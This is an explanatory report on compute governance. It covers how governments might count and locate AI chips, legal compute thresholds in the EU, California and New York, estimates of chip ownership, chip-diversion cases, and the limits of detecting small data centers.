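# Tracking AI computing power: how far governments can locate chips, cloud capacity and idle or older hardware

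## Why do governments want to track AI chips, and what must be true for it to work?

Compute governance regulates AI by counting, monitoring or restricting the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Governments already do this. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the chips that matter most for AI to Chinese organizations. The European Union and California apply safety duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Researchers have also drafted treaties under which states would inspect one another's data centers.

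All of this assumes that somebody can find the chips, identify who controls them and learn what they are used for. An export ban does little if nobody notices when chips reach the banned buyer through a third country. Governments also have reason to want to know what hardware their rivals have. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles pushed the United States to build more of its own. They think secrecy about large computing projects could increase suspicion between countries in a similar way.

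### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centers. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. One chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster that can work on a single task. Clusters sit in data centers, which are industrial buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. The largest are the size of several football fields. The company using the chips often rents them remotely from a compute provider, which may be Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller firm specializing in AI chips, called a neocloud.

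AI chips are used for both training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using a vast body of data. Inference means running the finished model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train, while a few GPUs are enough to run it. Inference still uses most AI compute because so many people use the models at once.

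FLOP counts arithmetic operations, such as the total used to train a model, while FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware performs per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect whether a set of chips can train a large model.

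### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues (nineteen researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI) base their case on four properties that they think compute has and the other inputs to AI mostly lack.

They argue that compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building for such a cluster also needs permits and an allocation of power. However, they caution that some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial plants, and that satellite images of a data center don't show whether its machines do AI work.

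Computing power is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same computing power at once. Ideas are harder to restrict, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Computing power is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, which nobody can do for a research team's talent.

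The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Among chip designers, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs in figures from 2021 to 2023, which exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Among the contract manufacturers that print circuits on silicon, TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced production processes in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the circuit onto the silicon with light of very short wavelength, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them.

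After that comes packaging, the step that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS that has no rival at comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A government with access to these few companies could learn how many new chips there are, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for chips near the state of the art. Access to these companies helps less once the chips are sold. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favors preserving the option of halting AI development, thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already in circulation.

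### What "tracking" can mean

"Tracking" a chip can mean knowing that it exists, who holds it, where it is, or what it computes. A government can know any one of these without knowing the others.

If manufacturers report their output, a government knows how many chips have been made, even if it cannot name a single buyer. To learn who holds each chip, it needs something like the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues describe. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, each chip would carry a unique identifier, and auditors would check the records for diversion, meaning the movement of chips to places or users the law does not allow. The holder may still not be the user, because a cloud provider can own a chip and rent it to a customer, possibly in another country, who decides what it works on.

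Locating chips is a separate problem. A registry may hold the address that the last buyer gave, which could be out of date or false. A satellite photograph shows a building but not whose chips are in it.

How a chip is being used is the hardest thing to establish. The chip receives only low-level instructions, from which it is difficult to infer the purpose of the work, and customers have good reasons to keep that work private. Cloud providers know how many chip-hours they bill each customer, which can rule out some projects. They can also look for differences in network traffic. A cluster that serves a model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

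What a government needs to know about AI chips depends on its purpose. To enforce an export ban, it needs to know who holds the chips and where they are. To enforce a limit on training, it needs to know at least something about how they are used. A treaty between rivals has to start by establishing which chips exist, because every later check will miss chips that a state never declared.

### Where the legal thresholds stand

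A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or a speed of hardware, above which a rule applies. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The amendments of July 2026 kept this threshold, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

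California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as shown in the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same 10^26 threshold from January 1, 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

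Fixed compute thresholds go out of date quickly. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) counted three or four models above the EU threshold and none above 10^26. Two years later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months. It also noted that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions.

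Both laws rely on developers to count their own operations, and neither creates a record of hardware that officials could use to check the total. An earlier American rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, came closer by requiring companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

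### From a threshold to a number of chips

The step from an amount of computation to a quantity of hardware is a single division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a share of their top speed, called utilization. If an H100 has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at about 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

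| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 50 years | 500 years |

By this estimate, a cluster just large enough to meet the executive order's reporting threshold would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the order's other threshold.

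A developer with 1,000 H100s would need most of a year to cross the EU's training-compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months since 2010. At that pace, the compute used in leading training runs would triple before the 1,000-chip run finished. One proposed treaty would start monitoring clusters at 16 chips, which fit into two servers and would take half a century to reach the EU threshold.

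This is why most proposals concentrate on large clusters. Only large clusters can finish such a run in useful time, and few exist. Ignoring smaller systems also spares universities, small firms and people with gaming computers from tracking. Sastry and colleagues recommend this exemption, largely to protect privacy.

### Five assumptions

The arithmetic does not by itself make tracking work. Five further things have to be true:

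1. Dangerous AI systems need large clusters.
2. Authorities can see large clusters, including those that nobody has declared.
3. Authorities can follow chips from the factory through every later sale.
4. Compute providers know whom they serve, even when the customer comes through an intermediary.
5. Authorities can ignore old, small and idle hardware, because even in combination it could not replace a large cluster.

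The first of these conditions matters most because it determines how small a cluster the other four must cover. Barnett splits it into two requirements: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and whatever people can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Better training methods weaken both. He collects estimates of how much the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year, and they range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At 3-fold, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need one twenty-seventh as much in three years, so 1,000 H100s would reach it in 11 days and 16 would reach it in under two years. At 60-fold, the 16 chips would need only ten months after a single year of progress.

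Training compute also misses some ways to get a capable model. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one at much lower cost, which is called distillation, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both as gaps in current thresholds. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and treats extra computation at inference, when a finished model is running, as a substitute for training compute. Barnett is somewhat less troubled by this, since a dangerous amount of inference may also require a large cluster.

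Some specialized abilities have never needed much hardware. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, outperformed humans with fewer than 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in six months.

Heim and colleagues reply that much depends on whether governments worry about relative or absolute capability. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best models will come from the few developers with the largest clusters, even if the cost of matching last year's models falls. That seems right, and it makes the first assumption fairly safe for a government that mainly wants to watch the leading developers. The assumption is much less safe for a government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, out of everyone's reach. The same ability will require fewer chips each year, so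 there will be more buildings, sales and customers to check.

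## How many AI chips exist, and how many can be traced to an owner?

No public list of the world's AI chips exists. The companies that design them do not consistently publish how many they sell, so outsiders estimate the number from financial accounts, analysts' reports, building permits and customs data. The most detailed public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. They imply that by the end of 2025 the industry had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and that a handful of named companies owned more than three-quarters of that computing power.

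### How outsiders count

The count starts with revenue, which Nvidia reports every quarter for its data-center division. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how the group estimates each chip model's share of that revenue, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, then divides by reported prices to get a number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extends the count to Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips together with Nvidia's make up the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

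The total also includes chips that owners have retired, and it leaves out hardware that Nvidia has made but not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 percent of its recent quarterly sales.

The next step is to divide the chips among owners, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership shows how indirect this is. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half divides up. They put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, which Epoch AI converts to 21 percent of data-center revenue. The group then corrects for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips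 than the average price suggests, by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is one half and the discount is 5 to 10 percent, large buyers get about 3 to 6 percent more chips than one would estimate from their spending.

Epoch AI used power capacity to estimate how many GPUs CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, added in 2025. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, but during 2025 it published only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that each GPU, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws between about 1,500 and 2,300 watts depending on the model, and concluded that CoreWeave had installed roughly 247,000 more. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

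That match is reassuring, but nobody followed any particular chip to CoreWeave or Microsoft. Analysts who "trace" chips to an owner this way multiply an estimated total by an estimated share.

Another approach is to catalog known data centers and estimate how many chips they hold. Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites in public sources and confirm the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. They have concentrated on sites large and visible enough to verify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cataloged sites held 15 percent of the world total.

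Customs records can show which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. In the ownership data, Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent. The two figures measure different things, because a company can own chips abroad, but part of the gap may come from smuggled chips, which the ownership figure excludes.

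### Chips or H100-equivalents?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the world total of 20.2 million into 15.7 million with a named corporate owner, 1.12 million belonging to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million belonging to others. They call the unit "chips", but it is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million in the same unit.

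The number of physical chips differs from the number of H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chip models. CoreWeave's estimated 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 852,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it supplies to Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Older chips and the weaker versions Nvidia designed for China can each count for less than one H100. H100-equivalents are the better unit for judging how large a model somebody could train, but an inspector checking a building against a declaration needs the number of physical chips.

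The 20.2 million figure is also a year old. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The TPUs from that single quarter equal a tenth of all the computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

### How much a small error hides

One percent of 20 million is 200,000. At 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about two weeks. They would make 12,500 clusters of 16, the size at which one proposed treaty would begin monitoring.

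The actual uncertainty is much larger than 1 percent. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Estimates like these are precise enough to show how fast the world's computing power is growing, or that Chinese companies own far less of it than American ones, but not to detect a missing cluster of 100,000 chips.

### Unknown owners, unknown places and unknown users

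The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other" group belong to several kinds of owners and are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of neoclouds may own most of the group's Nvidia chips. Another part belongs to projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", computing capacity that governments promote to reduce their countries' dependence on foreign providers. These projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Epoch AI can also identify some owners in the group, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

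Hidden capacity means chips that the authority meant to oversee them does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. That is true based on public sources, but a government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers would start with fewer unknowns. Those records can still list the wrong customer, as the diversion cases show.

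Far fewer chips can be traced to a location than to an owner. Cataloged sites hold about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the 20.2 million total. Even if every cataloged site belongs to a named company, more than 12 million H100-equivalents have a known owner but no cataloged address. Most of this gap would close if governments asked the owners, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China's computing power is harder to track from outside the country. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only some systems and information on China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

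Cloud providers' catalogs help a little. Amazon, Microsoft and Google list the regions where customers can rent computing power and the types of chip available in each, so researchers can work out which countries host which AI chips for public rental. The lists do not give quantities, so a region with a few dozen H100s looks the same as one with 50,000. They also omit the chips that companies keep for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud division and that Google uses part of its hardware for its own models and products. The provider that lists a chip may not own it, since Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its customers.

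A chip's owner may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so Epoch AI started a second database for users, described in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The distinction also matters for export controls. Aivres, a California server maker and subsidiary of China's Inspur Group, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. A New York Times investigation, reported by Asia Times, found that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

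### What a chip registry would record

A registry would replace estimates with records of individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them and production tracking in six. The regime they describe follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, with a presumption against any transfer out of the monitored system. Sastry and colleagues put more weight on sales and resales. A registry that covered a chip's whole life would need entries for at least these events:

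| Event | Who would report it | What the registry would record | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip factory and packaging company | Identifier and model | Compare output with deliveries of silicon and memory |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | Compare with the chip designer's sales records |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | New holder and address | See whether the two reports match |
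| Installation or move | Data center operator | Site and date | Visit the site or test the chip's location |
| Failure or return | Holder and manufacturer | Old entry closed, replacement entered | Confirm that the manufacturer received the old chip |
| Scrapping | Holder and recycler | Date and proof of destruction | Inspect the recycler's records and remains |

Chips are easiest to trace in the early steps, because so few companies make them. But Nvidia often delivers to a server maker first, so its sales record may name a company that will never run the chip. The finished server may then wait weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

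Returns and scrapping could easily produce errors in a registry as large as the clusters it is supposed to find. If owners replaced only 1 percent of a 20-million-chip stock each year, the registry would have to process 200,000 replacements annually. If it removed failed chips on the owner's word alone, some working chips could drop out of the record, by mistake or on purpose.

With every event recorded, auditors could check whether the totals balance:

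missing chips = chips made − chips in stock or transit − chips installed − chips scrapped

They would also need to check a sample of the hardware. If a fraction *f* of a holder's chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those is missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a holder has registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 are gone, asking to see 300 gives a 95 percent chance of detecting a missing chip. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves and can tell a real one from a copy.

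A registry could start with new chips and soon cover most of the world's computing power. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made after the registry starts would supply 60 percent of it after one year and 84 percent after two. Owners would still have to declare their older chips.

Tracking ownership would add little to the cost of a data-center GPU. Epoch AI puts the price at $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so even $100 of paperwork over a chip's life would add at most about a third of 1 percent. The companies with the most chips also need inventory systems anyway. The burden would be heavier for small resellers and owners of old hardware, for whom $100 might be a noticeable share of a chip's value.

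Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem. Companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, and a competitor who knew could guess how large a model they were planning. A list of chip locations would also help thieves and spies. A regulator could keep individual entries confidential and publish only totals, and suppliers already hold much of the information. This seems a good enough answer for a national registry, but it is a weaker one for an international registry, because governments may refuse to tell a foreign body where their military and intelligence agencies keep their chips.

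### What diversion cases show about tracing

Criminal cases and trade data give some idea of how reliable the existing records remain after a sale. The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). According to the indictment, the men placed orders through a company in Southeast Asia, whose executives helped them give the manufacturer false documents.

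The manufacturer sent auditors to check on this customer. Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed them nonworking copies while the real servers were on their way to China, and that cameras recorded people putting serial-number labels on the copies. One auditor allegedly received photos and videos of the copies instead of inspecting the servers, while the customer paid for his entertainment elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that there were thousands of copies.

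One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The indictment does not name Supermicro, which suspended the two employees among the accused, cut ties with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke its rules. The $2.5 billion figure covers everything sent to the Southeast Asian company, whether or not it reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The indictment alleges that most of the servers ended up in China, but it gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when it says $510 million worth arrived there.

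If the allegations are true, a registry built on the same paperwork would have shown nothing wrong, because the buyer existed, the address was a real warehouse, and the labels there carried serial numbers. Auditors would have needed to switch the machines on and read the identifiers from the chips rather than the labels.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

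US officials visited a data center of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary as early as September 2024. Some of the chips were still in their boxes, and the officials suspected that these might be sent on to China but had no firm evidence, according to a summary of New York Times reporting on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*). Nvidia said at the time that it had checked Megaspeed, found no Chinese shareholders and seen no sign of diversion. Megaspeed said that it complied fully with US export rules. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, has since questioned Nvidia's account of the ownership, describing a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

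On November 17, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June 2025, its agents and the Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia has begun an independent investigation into the national security concerns. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid news reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, which gives outsiders more reason to want someone other than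 Nvidia to count the chips.

A single visit to check on chips can establish little. An inspector who finds sealed boxes learns that the chips are there that day, but not whether they will still be there a month later. Even a visit by the chip's designer may have another purpose. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a $120 million order by a Chinese appliance company, so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that case as diverted.

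### What trade data add

Using customs records, which do not require a site visit, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS believes the true volume is almost certainly larger, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

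Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is more than 200 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS could identify. It is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs figures can disagree for other reasons, and national totals cannot identify buyers or individual chips.

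Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate the total AI computing power smuggled to China through 2025. The first starts from public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for doubtful cases, and scales them up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each probably handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist, who wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

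The evidence for these numbers is thin. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and only the Supermicro case has led to charges. Epoch AI is also largely guessing at the share of smuggling that comes to light, which it puts between 10 and 80 percent. Still, the central estimate is more than three times the 1 percent error discussed above. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies rather than the large American buyers. If so, the chips would make up about a fifth of the "other" group, and Nvidia would have recorded them as ordinary sales.

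The US government has responded by asking for more records along these routes. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, added license requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Licensing should give BIS a name and a destination before the chips leave. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer already had both, and prosecutors say the destination was false, so the new rule's effectiveness will depend heavily on whether anyone checks the chips after they arrive.

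## How small can a data center be before it cannot be found from outside?

Sales records and export licenses give an address for a chip, but that address can be false. A government can also search for data centers directly, even in a country that shares no records. A large data center needs heavy power connections, and because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, it also needs a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. A small one needs much less of both, and a small enough one looks from outside like a supermarket or an office.

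### The visible signs

Epoch AI's researchers recognize modern AI data centers in satellite images by a combination of features that warehouses and factories rarely have. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, run along its sides, and a substation connects the site to the grid.

The researchers usually have a lead before they look at images. For example, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for recently cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rates satellite images as good for following construction at known sites but poor for finding data centers without a lead.

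One reason is that commercial images are expensive. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a single pass over a country the size of Egypt would cost at least about $15 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel is 10 meters wide. A building of 2,000 square meters, which Koopmanschap and Barten think could house 10,000 H100-equivalents, covers 20 pixels. A 12-meter shipping container, which could house 100 H100-equivalents, covers less than a third of a pixel.

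Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its computing power from the cooling equipment:

power used by the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and measured their fans. It calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Product specifications suggest that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

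Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across, from the side as well as from above. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight over xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines after residents complained. Another country could refuse to allow such a flight over its territory.

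Thermal cameras can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), which photographs heat from space, published an image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The image showed which chillers and transformers were in use, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The site belongs to a bitcoin company, and the heat from bitcoin mining looks much like the heat from AI.

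Permit records can reveal some data centers that other methods miss. American data centers normally need air-quality permits because their diesel generators pollute, and the applications often include the address, the owner and the number of buildings. But the rules on publishing permits differ between countries and even between towns. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no public list of planned data centers, so the company had to compile its own.

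Electricity companies record how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night, whereas a data center's consumption is high and nearly constant. A government can require electricity companies in its own country to hand over these records, but it would need another country's cooperation to see that country's records.

People who build, supply or work in a data center may also report it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well and note that they have strong precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds that suppliers could help because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. Smaller sites have fewer employees and buy less equipment, so fewer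 people could report them.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs fade as a data center gets smaller. They assume that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | What else has similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | The largest factories and cryptocurrency mines |
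| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten give no power figure for 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the table multiplies their figure for 10,000 by ten. The true number may be higher. Colossus has 200,000 GPUs and a published capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per GPU. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 150 MW. Either way, the site would be a very large industrial project, which they think would be difficult to hide.

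At 10,000 chips, the best clue is a building with more cooling than its size would suggest. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so in the United States they mostly serve very large buildings. About 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. An array of towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building would look odd.

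Even large data centers do not always have obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard design has none, yet a building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which would probably draw well over 10 MW. Analysts can still recognize these buildings because they know Amazon's design, but they might miss a similar building by an unfamiliar developer. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

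A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Many hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices have the same equipment. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container with two to six cooling units, of a general type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sharper photographs would do little to help identify such sites, because they have no distinctive exterior features.

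Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 MW, but that does not prove the customer is running AI. The customer could also be a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A search for 1 MW loads would also turn up cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, a utility would be looking for one mid-size customer among millions.

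All of these methods detect buildings, heat or electricity, while the rules concern computing power. Newer chips deliver more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW share of the site would therefore grow from about 8,400 to about 23,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, 23,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about four months. If analysts cannot find sites below 10 MW, the computing power they can miss in one building will keep growing as chips improve.

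### The test behind the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single project, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

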